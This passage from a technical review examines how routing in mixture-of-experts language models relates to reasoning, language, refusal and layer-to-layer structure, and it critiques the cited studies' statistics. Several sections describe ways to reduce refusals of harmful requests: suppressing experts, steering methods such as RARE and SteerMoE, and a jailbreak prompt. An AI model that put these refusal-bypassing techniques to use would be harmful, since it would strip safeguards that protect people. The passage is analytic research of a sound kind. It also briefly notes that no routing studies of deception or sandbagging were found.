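Shuffling the readings lowered the largest correlation to 0.005, and a second sample of tokens gave the same modules. So the matches are not due to chance, but they could still come from vocabulary, because routers respond to particular tokens. A module that is active on "But" will correlate with any reading that changes at that token.

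The name given to the best match also depends heavily on interpretation. The words nearest to the drift axis are mostly non-English, including transliterated Bengali. The team reads the axis as a sign of reconsideration because the module matched to it is active on "But" and "Wait". The module and the axis do vary together, but this is not independent evidence for that reading, because the team used the module to arrive at it.

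Modules of this kind are also poor inputs for predicting correctness. Because it has no negative weights, a single module cannot represent "expert A rather than expert B". A selector that used eight modules to pick answers did slightly worse than random choice at low and medium effort.

### Choosing among finished answers

If the readings carry information about correctness, they should help to pick a good answer from many. The team sampled 64 runs for each of 120 questions from four mathematics competitions. They trained a logistic classifier on one competition and used it unchanged on the other three, repeating this for every choice of training competition. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with the gpt-oss figures averaged over effort settings:

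| Model | Random run | Best by word counts | Best by J64 | Best by R64 | Majority vote | Vote weighted by R64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.5 | 58.2 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.4 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 70.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | 78.8 | 87.2 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | 60.9 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 | 73.1 |

R64 beats a random pick in every row, but it beats word counts only in gpt-oss-20b. Majority voting, which needs no access to the model's internals, does better than any method that picks a single run. Weighting the votes by R64 improves the result in seven of the eight settings. Some of these gains are tiny, such as the 0.3 percentage points for Qwen Thinking, which is less than half a question out of 120.

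The classifier was more useful on the 223 cases that majority voting got wrong. There, R64 picked a correct run 14.1% of the time and J64 17.0%, compared with 12.3% for word counts and 8.7% for random choice.

Using named axes does not improve this accuracy. Replacing the J64 axes with 64 principal components of the same hidden states gave slightly better results, within the margin of error. Predicting correctness directly from the routing numbers, without first translating them into J64, changed accuracy by 0.1 points on average. J64's advantage over these alternatives is therefore that people can read it.

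### Stopping unpromising attempts

A second use saves computation during generation. Every 256 tokens, a classifier estimates from the latest window how likely the run is to fail. The controller adds up how far these estimates exceed a typical value *κ*:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *κ*)

When *S* crosses a threshold, the controller abandons the run and starts again. For example, with *κ* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 bring *S* to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the run ends after the third window. The controller can restart only a limited number of times, and it always lets the last attempt finish.

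A single uninterrupted run of gpt-oss-20b at high effort answered correctly 56.8% of the time. At about 1.4 times the computation, the controller reached 60.8% with R64 and 62.2% with J64. A control swapped the sequences of scores between runs on the same question, so the controller could still restart runs but its scores no longer indicated which run was going badly. Accuracy in this control was 57.8%. For Qwen Thinking, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.9% with R64 at about 1.65 times the computation, compared with 78.5% for the control.

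These gains are modest but better supported than the selection results, because the control isolates information about the individual run. They come from replaying stored runs, not from a live system.

### Editing the router

The last experiments change the router's logits in gpt-oss-20b at low effort. In the first, the team chose two experts in each of 12 layers whose outputs push the hidden state towards the case-splitting axes, and raised their logits. They ran ten problems 16 times each. Accuracy fell from 38.1% to zero, and 98% of runs hit the length limit. An equally strong edit to unrelated experts reduced accuracy as much, but the runs failed differently. One run with the targeted edit produced 100 headings of the form "Case *n*", while none of the 160 runs with the unrelated edit produced any. This supports a link between the targeted experts and case-splitting, though the edit was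 strong enough to make the model useless.

The second experiment lowered the logits of five experts that incorrect runs use more often, especially in the middle of the reasoning. Only one of them, at layer 20, pushes hidden states towards axes that the team interprets as lingering on the problem without solving it. Over 12 problems, with 192 runs per condition, the stronger version of the edit gave 78 correct answers, compared with 73 for the unedited model and 69 for an equally strong random edit. If the runs were independent, chance alone would often produce gaps of this size. The effect on length is clearer, as the targeted edit shortened answers by 46 tokens on average, while the random edit lengthened them by 48.

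*Beyond the Trace* highlights a geometry problem where the model with the targeted edit derived the exact answer instead of guessing from decimals. Judging by the accuracies in the paper's appendix, the model solved this problem in two of 16 runs with that edit, and it also solved it twice with a random edit. The example illustrates a change in reasoning, but it is not evidence that the targeted edit helps the model solve such problems.

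Most of the experts chosen for editing were not those with the largest R64 weights. The layer-20 expert ranked 80th of 96 by its weight on the "hovering" axis it was supposed to control. Ridge regression gives larger weights to experts whose usage varies a lot and helps predict the reading, but these may not be the experts that cause it. Editing the top experts on an R64 axis is therefore not a reliable way to change a behaviour.

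### Beyond competition mathematics

Almost all of this evidence comes from competition mathematics, where words for cases, symbols and constraints are common. The exception is answer selection with newly trained classifiers on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Averaged over five settings, R64 improved on a random pick by 4.3 points and J64 by 4.6. Word counts gained 1.8 points, not distinguishable from zero. The paper did not test posture, strain, the modules or the edits on science questions.

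*Routes of Reasoning* tested transfer across more subjects, using its own labels for types of reasoning. Its classifier, based on expert-selection rates, had a macro-F1 of 0.701 within a dataset and 0.561 on other datasets, which included code, science and general knowledge. Always guessing the most common label would score 0.096. Routing therefore carries some information about the type of reasoning across subjects, but an axis fitted on one subject loses accuracy on others. R64 may also lose accuracy on new subjects. Each new model also needs its own J64 axes, because axis 30 in one model has no connection to axis 30 in another.

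## What routing has been found to separate

Most routing studies test simpler distinctions than posture or strain, such as two senses of a word, two languages, or harmful and harmless requests. Routing differs in each case, but the size of the difference varies widely, and many of the studies lack a control that would show what caused it.

### Word senses

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (*Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, 2025) tested whether routing reflects a word's meaning as well as its spelling. They used 1,000 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. The two sentences in each pair share a target word, used in either the same sense or different senses. They asked DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral-8x7B and Mixtral-8x22B to define the word in each sentence, then counted how many selected experts the two sentences shared at each layer.

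Raw counts are not comparable between these models, because Mixtral selects two of eight experts and R1 selects eight of 256. Two random selections of *k* experts from *E* share *k*²/*E* on average, which is 0.5 for Mixtral and 0.25 for R1. The study corrects for this:

score = (observed overlap − *k*²/*E*) / (*k* − *k*²/*E*)

Identical selections score 1 and random ones average 0. In R1, two selections that share four of their eight experts score (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.48.

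Same-sense pairs shared more experts than different-sense pairs in all three models, with *t* statistics of 12.1 for R1, 11.1 for Mixtral-8x22B and 7.82 for Mixtral-8x7B. If the pairs were split evenly between the two conditions, the gaps are about 0.77, 0.70 and 0.49 standard deviations. If the scores were also normally distributed, a random same-sense pair would share more experts than a random different-sense pair 71%, 69% and 64% of the time. The average difference is clear, but the overlap in experts only weakly predicts whether a given pair has the same sense. The difference was largest in the middle layers.

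The comparison does not control for other similarities between the sentences. Two sentences that use "bank" for the side of a river probably also share words such as "water" and "boat", so the overlap could reflect a similar context rather than the sense of the target word. Matching the two kinds of pair on a text-only measure of similarity would help separate these explanations. The claim that specialisation appears with scale is also uncertain, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge, because R1 and Mixtral differ in training and number of experts as well as size.

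They also report that R1 has experts for particular kinds of thinking. They trained a sparse autoencoder on 200,000 tokens that R1 produced while playing a science game, and found that tokens with a shared feature tended to go to the same experts. For example, "hypothesis", "analyzing" and "scientific" went most often to the same five experts. But three of those experts (15, 81 and 89) were also among the five most frequent for "floor" and "walls". These three may just receive many tokens at that layer, and the study did not compare the overlap with that of randomly chosen tokens.

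### The same token after different reasoning

Chen and colleagues found that routing at Qwen's end-of-message marker differs between problems. They also sampled 64 answers to each problem and tested whether answers to the same problem reached the same final result when their routing was similar.

For each answer, they averaged the routing weights over 16 tokens, starting at the marker that opens the final answer. They then found the answer with the most similar routing and checked whether the two results matched. If *p* is the share of matches and *b* the share expected by chance, the score is

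(*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

For instance, if 64 answers split evenly between two results, *b* is 0.49, and a match rate of 79% gives a score of 0.59. Scores averaged 0.86 on the science benchmark GPQA, and 0.59 and 0.54 on two mathematics competitions, across eight models and 1,180 model-problem pairs. Windows of the same length at random positions scored about zero.

However, the 16-token window includes the beginning of the answer. Two runs that both write "42" send the same tokens through the routers, and Nuriyev and Kulp showed that expert selections reveal much of a text. The score is highest on GPQA, a multiple-choice test where the answer can be a single letter. Routing at the opening marker alone also predicted agreement, though less well. This is better evidence because the router has not yet processed the answer, but the model may have stated its result earlier in its reasoning, so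 the routing could still reflect a conclusion already in the text.

Chen and colleagues use the 16-token window to choose, from the 64 answers, the one whose routing is most similar to that of its ten nearest neighbours. This gave 73.9% accuracy on mathematics and science questions, compared with 73.6% for majority voting. The method finds a common answer without comparing text, which is useful for code, where two correct programs rarely match word for word. Like majority voting, it picks a wrong answer when most runs make the same mistake.

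### Languages

Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing separates languages most in the first and last layers. They compared English with 12 other languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, Phi-3.5-MoE and OLMoE, using parallel translations from FLORES-200. For each sentence, they averaged the routers' softmax probabilities and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the translation and the English version, adjusting for how concentrated routing is at each layer. Because the texts are translations, differences in topic cannot explain the result, though differences in script or in the number of tokens per sentence could.

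Related languages, such as Bengali and Assamese, had similar routing even in the middle layers. In the last layers, tokens from one non-English sentence tended to go to the same few experts. An axis that separates languages should therefore be easiest to find in the last layers, but it may partly reflect the language the model is about to generate.

The models also did better at reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. If the second range comes from 12 languages, it is weak evidence, since the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.5 would run from about −0.83 to 0.10. A lack of training data in some languages could also cause both their unusual routing and their poor accuracy.

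To test for a causal link, the same team changed the routing. They first found experts that run much more often on English mathematics problems than on general English text. They then raised these experts' logits in the middle layers while the model solved problems in other languages. In Qwen and Phi, they added half the standard deviation of the token's logits. In gpt-oss-20b, they forced the router to select the experts. The table shows accuracy on 250 problems in each of ten languages other than English, on the same problems in English, and on medical questions in 13 other languages, for which they chose medical experts in the same way:

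| Model | Mathematics experts raised | Mathematics, other languages | Mathematics, English | Medicine, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 95.2% → 94.8% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 88.0% → 85.6% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 89.6% → 89.2% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

The gains are small but appear in all six tests. English mathematics did not improve, so the edit doesn't seem to help with mathematics in general. Changing layers slightly outside the chosen range lowered accuracy, as did suppressing the experts that run mainly on other languages. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit and the threshold for choosing experts separately for each model, which would inflate the gains if they used the test questions for tuning. Results for individual languages are noisy. In gpt-oss-20b, Swahili gained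 9.6 points while Chinese lost 2.8.

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* tests the role of depth by blocking experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each language, the study blocked the experts that run mostly on that language, in the early, middle or late layers. The table gives averages over eight languages on a mathematics test:

| Blocked layers | Correct answers | Answers in the language of the question |
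|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking early experts mainly affected understanding. In Swahili, for example, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Blocking late experts mainly affected the language of the answer. For French questions, the share of answers in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy rose slightly. Blocking experts that belong to other languages changed little, which shows that the damage depends on which experts are blocked.

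The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because those layers have the fewest language-specific experts to block. Blocking the same number of experts at each depth would show whether the middle layers matter less. Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence that a difference in routing affects the model's behavior, because the effects are large and specific to the language.

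The same study also steered the middle layers towards experts associated with English or Chinese. Average accuracy on a second mathematics test rose from 80.8% to 82.7% with English steering and to 81.5% with Chinese steering. The accuracies for single languages are all multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests 125 questions per language. If so, out of 750 questions, English steering added 14 correct answers, nine of them in Swahili, and Chinese steering added five. The paper concludes that steering works best between related languages, but accuracy in German did not improve with English steering and rose 0.8 points with Chinese steering.

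### Harmful and harmless requests

Siddiky ran ten benign and ten harmful prompts through Mixtral, and the two groups had similar routing on every overall measure. For example, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 24.4% of selections for benign prompts and 23.7% for harmful ones. Usage differed between the groups by at least five percentage points in 40 of the 256 combinations of layer and expert, of which 22 ran more often on benign prompts and 18 on harmful ones.

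Chance could produce about 40 such combinations. If an expert's share of selections varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the difference between two averages of ten prompts has a standard error of 8 × √(2/10) = 3.6 points. A gap of at least 5 points would then occur by chance about 16% of the time, or for roughly 41 of 256 combinations. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the expected number is 16. The paper does not report this variation, but it seems substantial. The highest share in a single prompt averaged 34–37%, while the highest share after averaging each group was about 27%, so different prompts must favour different experts.

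The sample is also too small to rule out a real difference. For a single expert chosen in advance, ten prompts per group give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. After a correction for 256 comparisons, the gap would have to exceed two standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The 20 prompts did not produce an obvious split, but the results cannot distinguish a modest difference from no difference, or identify which experts are responsible. The 40 combinations were not tested with held-out prompts or shuffled labels, so they are only candidates for further testing.

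Siddiky then suppressed the five experts that most favoured benign prompts and ran 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. Suppressing five experts chosen by gradient score reduced refusals from 34 to 22. But the unmodified model refused 24 prompts in one run and 34 in the other, a difference as large as the first effect. An exact test on only the prompts whose outcome changed gives *p* ≈ 0.08 for the first set of experts and 0.008 for the second. The second result is therefore unlikely to be noise, but suppressing any five experts might reduce refusals. A comparison with five randomly chosen experts would test this.

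Mixtral may also be a poor model for such a search. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) used entropy to measure how widely the routing difference between harmful and harmless prompts was spread over experts, with higher entropy meaning a wider spread. It compared Mixtral with an OpenAI gpt-oss model and OLMoE under three system prompts. With no system prompt, the entropy for each token's top-ranked expert was 3.17 in Mixtral, 1.66 in OLMoE and 1.42 in gpt-oss. Mixtral had the highest value in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. The paper suggests that each of Mixtral's eight large experts per layer has to handle many kinds of input. If so, the weak separation Siddiky found may not carry over to models with many small experts.

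### Requests and responses

A difference in routing between harmful and harmless prompts could reflect what the user asks for or how the model responds. Zhang and colleagues used three comparisons to try to separate these effects and concluded that routing depends mainly on the request.

In the first, they took harmful requests and ran two prewritten continuations of each through the model, one refusing and one complying. As a control, they compared refusals of different requests. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between routing probabilities, and how many of the eight most heavily weighted experts per layer the two texts shared:

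| Model | Shared experts: refusal and compliance, same request | Shared experts: refusals, different requests | Divergence: same request | Divergence: different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

Changing the request altered routing more than changing the response did in all three models. In Qwen, the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. The divergence differs by a factor of 26, but the number of shared experts differs by less than half an expert. The paper does not report the number of pairs or the variation between them, so it is unclear how consistent the results are.

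For the second comparison, Zhang and colleagues added the same refusal-inducing prefix to coding and translation requests. The prefix changed routing very little, with divergences of 0.010 and 0.035 within the two tasks. The divergence between coding and translation was much larger, at 0.415 without the prefix and 0.338 with it. But the within-task comparison measured the same request tokens with and without the prefix, excluding the prefix's own tokens, while the between-task comparison measured different tokens. The translation requests came from a Cherokee-English dataset, so the large divergence may reflect vocabulary and language as much as the task. The measurements cover only the request, so they cannot show how routing changes as the model refuses.

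The third is the comparison of harmful requests with matched harmless rewrites. Routing diverged less than half as much within these pairs as within random pairs. In one pair, the requests are how to steal someone's identity and how to get a legal identity. Requests matched this closely share most of their words, so their routing would be similar even if it didn't depend on topic. Other pairs are matched more loosely, such as a request about breaking up a marriage and one about courting a girl.

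The three comparisons agree, but they do not rule out a routing axis for refusal. Divergence measures how large a change is but not how consistent it is, and an axis depends on both. Suppose one expert's probability averages 0.20 when the model complies and 0.22 when it refuses, with a standard deviation of 0.05 due to differences between topics. Across all prompts, *d′* is 0.4. But if the difference within matched pairs has a standard deviation of 0.005, the same change is four standard deviations. An average over all experts and layers could easily miss it.

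### Steering without changing the experts

Zhang and colleagues also have evidence from steering, which adds a vector to a model's hidden states to make a behaviour more or less likely. Four existing methods for stopping the model from refusing succeeded on an average of 9.5% of harmful instructions in Mixtral. When the model reused the expert choices from an unsteered run, the same methods succeeded on 51.8%. The model can therefore switch from refusing to complying without switching experts.

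The RARE method steers with only the router-blind part of the steering vector *u*, (*I* − *P*)*u*. Because this can still affect later routers, RARE also resets the router-visible part of the hidden state at selected later layers to its value in the unsteered run. With both steps, average steering success across six models rose from 14.6% to 53.3%, with gains of 20 to 64 percentage points. The steered models still lost general ability, and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 77.8% to 67.8%.

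The experiment does not show which of the two steps matters. In Mixtral, the visible subspace has at most eight of 4,096 dimensions and would contain about 0.2% of a random vector's squared length. Either the steering vector points unusually strongly towards the router's rows, or the resets at later layers account for most of the effect. Removing eight random dimensions instead would be a useful control. The steering strength may also favour RARE, because the comparison without the two steps used the same strength, which appears to be the one that worked best with both steps in place.

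Routing may still influence refusals despite the success with fixed routing. SteerMoE, the method of Fayyaz and colleagues, changes which experts run and succeeded on 46.3% of instructions in the same tests. That version also included a jailbreak prompt, a text written to bypass refusals, so its success cannot be attributed to the change in experts alone.

### How a topic axis can look like a refusal axis

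Zhang and colleagues built their steering vectors from 200 harmful instructions and 200 ordinary ones, taken from separate datasets. The two sets differ in topic and wording as well as harmfulness, so part of each vector may represent topic. That could explain why the unmodified vectors sent tokens to unsuitable experts. A routing axis fitted to the same two sets would have the same problem.

Suppose logits vary along two independent directions, one for topic and one for refusal. The average harmless prompt is at (0, 0) and the average harmful prompt is at (2, 0.2), because the harmful prompts are mostly about weapons and drugs. The difference of means gives the axis (2, 0.2). The two averages score 0 and 4.04 on this axis, so the threshold halfway between them is 2.02. A chemistry student's harmless question about explosives, at (2, 0), scores 4 and is classified as a refusal. A fraudulent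 banking request that the model refuses, at (0, 0.2), scores 0.04 and is classified as harmless. The axis would still do well on held-out prompts from the original datasets, because topic and refusal are correlated there.

Routing differences between kinds of task are large enough for this to be a serious concern. Avinash found that in OLMoE, prompts from the same task category were routed more similarly than prompts from different categories, by 1.44 standard deviations, and none of the categories involved refusals. This shows how strongly expert usage can vary with a prompt's subject and wording, though the figure measures similarity between pairs of prompts and is not the *d′* of an axis.

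A model processes the prompt before it writes anything, so routing on the prompt is the same whether a sampled answer refuses or complies. An axis scored on prompt tokens can therefore predict refusals only from differences between requests. Finding an axis for the response itself requires response tokens, but refusals and helpful answers use different words from the start, so the axis may reflect token identity rather than refusal.

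A better design would include refused and answered requests on every topic, and test the axis on topics not used to fit it. It would also include harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. If the axis represents refusal, these should score like other refused requests. If they score like harmless requests that the model answers, the axis is more likely to represent harmfulness. If scores follow the subject matter, it is a topic axis.

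### Deception and evaluation awareness

An arXiv search found no routing studies of deception or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In the nearest result, Zhang and colleagues used RARE to make six models favour true answers over common misconceptions, raising average accuracy from 41.0% to 58.6%. The models can thus become more accurate with little change in routing. However, the test concerns false beliefs rather than deliberate deception, and it does not measure whether routing differs between true and false answers.

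Devbunova's probes for evaluation awareness used the hidden states of a model without experts and mostly detected the prompt's format. A routing study would also need to separate the prompt's purpose from its format. A study of personas would face a similar difficulty, because a persona changes a model's vocabulary and style, and Wang and colleagues found that the writer's identity affects expert use about as much as the problem does.

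## Following an axis from layer to layer

A token passes through many routers, 48 of them in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so an analyst who finds an axis at layer 12 will want to know whether the router at layer 13 responds to the same distinction. Weights on experts do not carry over, because experts are numbered arbitrarily at each layer, and "expert 1 minus expert 2" would compare two unrelated experts at layer 13. Weights on control coordinates do not carry over either, because the coordinates can be rotated without changing the logits. A hidden-state axis is more likely to carry over, since every layer adds to the same running state, but the next router may barely respond to it.

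Suppose the next router after the toy one has the rows (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the token (3, 1, 5) reaches it unchanged. The token's logits were 6, 2 and 4 at the first router and are 2, 10 and 6 at the second, so "expert 1 minus expert 2" goes from 4 to −8. The third coordinate had no effect on the first router but largely determines the second router's choice. In hidden-state space, the first router's axis is (1, −1, 0), and only a quarter of its squared length lies in the second router's control subspace.

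### How the visible part changes with depth

Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict each token's top-ranked expert at the next layer. Probes on the current layer's visible component were right about 35% of the time, while probes on its blind component were right about 65% to 75% of the time. They conclude that the routing signal rotates from layer to layer, and that experts turn the blind component of one layer into the routing signal of the next.

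Their claim that the visible part has "almost no information" about the next choice is too strong. With 32 to 128 evenly used experts, guessing would succeed 1% to 3% of the time. The comparison also does not correct for the blind component's much larger size.

Between adjacent layers, each token's blind components had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90 over most of the network, while its visible parts were much less similar. But this difference would appear even if the hidden state did not change. If two OLMoE routers read unrelated 64-dimensional subspaces of the same 2,048-dimensional vector, the visible parts would have a similarity of about 0.03 and the blind components about 0.97. The measurement therefore shows that successive routers read different directions, but not that the layers in between rewrote the signal.

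Work on faster inference suggests that much of the information the next router uses is already present one layer earlier. *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) describes a system that uses the next layer's router weights to predict, one layer ahead, which experts the model will need. The predictions covered 64.7% of selections overall, but from 1% to 84% in individual layers. *LayerScope* (2025) likewise reports that patterns linking the expert selections of neighbouring layers differ between groups of layers in Mixtral, DeepSeek, Moonlight and Qwen3 models. An axis may therefore be easier to follow through some parts of a network than others.

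### Expert paths

One way to study several layers together is to record each token's expert path, usually the top-ranked expert at every layer, instead of using axes. Ye and colleagues plotted the paths of 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons marked type annotations in code, introduced lists or explanations, or separated hours from minutes. These three uses followed visibly different bundles of paths. All three plots arrange the experts at each layer in the same order, which was computed from the pooled tokens to keep line crossings few, so the layout did not create the difference.

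An axis that seems to sort colons by function might instead reflect the text around them. A colon in "09:30" follows a digit, while one in a type annotation follows a variable name, and attention brings this information into the colon's hidden state. Testing colons that follow a digit but have another role, as in "The winners in 2024:", would help to separate the effect of a colon's function from that of its neighbours.

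The same team then collected paths for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. With 32 experts in each of these nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths. Tokens that share a path were routed alike at every layer. One group of such tokens contained "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents 海外 and 境外. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat. A third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald.

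To find out whether the visible part is responsible for these groups, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each of the nine layers, and grouped the tokens that stayed together throughout. They did this separately for the visible part, the blind component and the whole hidden state, and sampled 100 groups from each:

| Vectors used for clustering | Distinct tokens among ten samples from a group |
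|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Whole hidden state | 1.4 |
| Blind component | 1.1 |

An automated rater found at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases, so the relevant difference is in what organises the groups. Blind groups mostly repeat a single token, while visible groups contain different tokens with a similar function. This test does not correct for the difference in size either.

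Ye and colleagues go further and argue that paths, rather than experts, are the natural unit of interpretation, while Herbst and colleagues argue for the single expert. The clustering test cannot show which view is right, because it has no groups based on a single layer. Paths also divide tokens into much smaller groups than experts do, and smaller groups tend to be more uniform regardless of what the model does.

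Other studies support the idea that routing in the middle layers depends on more than the token itself. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* measured a first-layer routing similarity of 0.828 between occurrences of the same token and about 0.09 between different tokens. Around layers 14 to 20, the similarity fell for the same token and rose for different tokens. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 24 layers of 16 experts and found frequent paths for punctuation, people's names, verbs of speech and expressions of time.

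Whole paths are too specific for most analyses, however. In that model, 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different paths, so at least 74% of the tokens shared their path with no other token. That many tokens can use only a tiny fraction of the 10²⁹ possible paths, a result that Gu and colleagues emphasise. Over shorter stretches, like the nine layers in gpt-oss-20b, more tokens share a path and can be compared.

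An analyst can also use tokens' paths to renumber experts. Gu and colleagues count how often tokens go from each expert at one layer to each expert at the next, then choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total count. After this renumbering, a token's top-ranked expert had the same number at neighbouring layers 62% of the time, compared with about 6% if the choices at the two layers were unrelated and all 16 experts were used equally. An analyst could use the matching to carry a usage axis across layers, but 38% of tokens would not follow it.

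### Aligning two layers

Renumbering only swaps coordinates. Procrustes alignment also allows rotations and reflections, which suits control coordinates because their basis is arbitrary in exactly this way. For two layers it has four steps:

1. Run the same tokens through both layers and record their control coordinates, with one row per token, as *X* and *Y*.
2. Subtract each coordinate's mean, and divide all of *X* by one number and all of *Y* by another so that they have the same overall size.
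3. Compute *X*ᵀ*Y* and its singular value decomposition, *C*Σ*D*ᵀ.
4. Rotate the first layer's coordinates by *R* = *CD*ᵀ.

This *R* minimises the squared distance ‖*XR* − *Y*‖², which equals ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² minus twice the trace of *R*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*Y*. Rotation cannot change the first two terms, so the best *R* maximises the trace. The maximum trace is the sum of the singular values in Σ.

Three tokens in two dimensions are enough for an example:

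| Token | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

A quarter turn takes every token from its first position to its second, even though the coordinates look unrelated. The singular values are 3 and 1, which sum to 4, and the squared lengths of *X* and *Y* are 4 each, so the squared distance remaining after the turn is 4 + 4 − 2 × 4 = 0. The same turn converts the axis (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the tokens score 1, 0 and −1 on either axis.

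Real layers never match exactly, and a rotation fitted on too few tokens fits noise. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* that this makes layers appear more alike than they are. In their worst cases, halving the error requires four times as many inputs. Control subspaces make the problem manageable, because a rotation in OLMoE's 63 control dimensions has 1,953 free parameters, compared with about 2.1 million for its full hidden state.

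### From two layers to many

Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-way Representation Alignment* that when each pair of spaces is aligned separately, going from one space to another through a third can give a different result from going directly. If layers are aligned this way, an axis carried from layer 3 to layer 5 could depend on whether it passed through layer 4.

Generalised Procrustes analysis avoids this by giving each layer ℓ one rotation, *Q*ℓ, into a shared space. It averages each token's rotated coordinates over all layers, then rotates every layer to match that average as closely as possible, and repeats both steps until the average stops changing. A control axis *a* at layer ℓ then becomes *Q*ₘ*Q*ℓᵀ*a* at layer *m*, regardless of which layers it is mapped through in between.

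*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) notes that the procedure may stop at a local optimum, so repeating it from several starting points is worthwhile. The shared space also has no natural axes, because rotating all the layers together leaves the fit unchanged. "Shared coordinate 5" is therefore as arbitrary as "control coordinate 5" was at a single layer.

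### One transition for all layers

Labzin and colleagues applied this alignment to four models, using text from Wikipedia, and asked whether a single rule describes how routing states change with depth. Writing *z*ℓ for a token's aligned control coordinates at layer ℓ, they fitted

*z*ℓ₊₁ ≈ *Az*ℓ + *b*

with the same *A* and *b* for every pair of neighbouring layers. The table gives R², the share of variance explained on held-out tokens. "No change" means predicting that the aligned state stays as it is.

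| Model | Shared rule, raw coordinates | No change, aligned | Shared rule, aligned | Separate rule per layer | Shared ÷ separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 88% |
| OLMoE | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 88% |
| Phi-tiny-MoE | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 90% |
| IBM research model | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 79% |

Alignment raised R² from 0.03–0.22 to 0.39–0.71, and the shared rule achieved 79% to 90% of what separate rules achieved. Replacing the fitted rotations with random ones gave an R² of only 0.03–0.22, and shuffling which tokens were matched across layers removed nearly all of the gain. So the improvement comes from matching the same tokens across layers, and much of what looks like a new routing signal at each layer is an earlier one in different coordinates.

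In Granite, OLMoE and Phi, predicting no change accounts for over half of the explained variance without any rule. The saving in parameters is also smaller than the paper suggests. It counts about 4,000 for OLMoE's shared rule and 60,500 for separate rules, but leaves out the rotations, which have about 31,000 free parameters over 16 layers and which separate rules do not need. Even separate rules leave 21% to 51% of the variance unexplained, so an axis carried over many layers will gradually stop matching what the routers do.

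### Is the predictability specific to routing?

Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so almost any summary of them might be predictable. To test this, Labzin and colleagues compared the control coordinates with an equal number of principal components, as in their test of how many selected experts a decoder recovers. The table adds how well each set predicts itself at the next layer:

| Model | Next-layer R², control | Next-layer R², components | Experts recovered, control | Experts recovered, components |
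|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.542 | 0.855 | 99.9% | 79.8% |
| OLMoE | 0.500 | 0.788 | 99.8% | 66.9% |
| Phi-tiny-MoE | 0.424 | 0.861 | 98.9% | 40.5% |
| IBM research model | 0.371 | 0.806 | 99.8% | 58.9% |

In every model, principal components, the directions of largest variance, are much easier to predict from layer to layer than routing states, but they recover the expert choices much less well. Predictability from layer to layer is therefore a general property of hidden states.

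The result for Phi calls for caution because its R² is 0.424 here but 0.707 in the paper's main comparison, while the other three models differ by at most 0.015. The two tests used different held-out samples, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap in only one model, and the paper does not discuss it. Without Phi, the aligned R² ranges from 0.39 to 0.54.

A higher R² can accompany worse routing. When the team kept only two of the 63 control dimensions in OLMoE, R² rose from 0.487 to 0.695. But routing with the predicted states then increased the model's prediction loss by 0.593, compared with 0.118 when all 63 dimensions were kept.

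### Replacing the real routing states

A stronger test makes the model use the predictions. At selected layers, Labzin and colleagues replaced the real routing state with one carried forward from an earlier layer, and measured the increase in prediction loss. For layers 9 to 13 of Granite, averaged over three samples of text, the results were:

| Source of the replacement state | Increase in loss |
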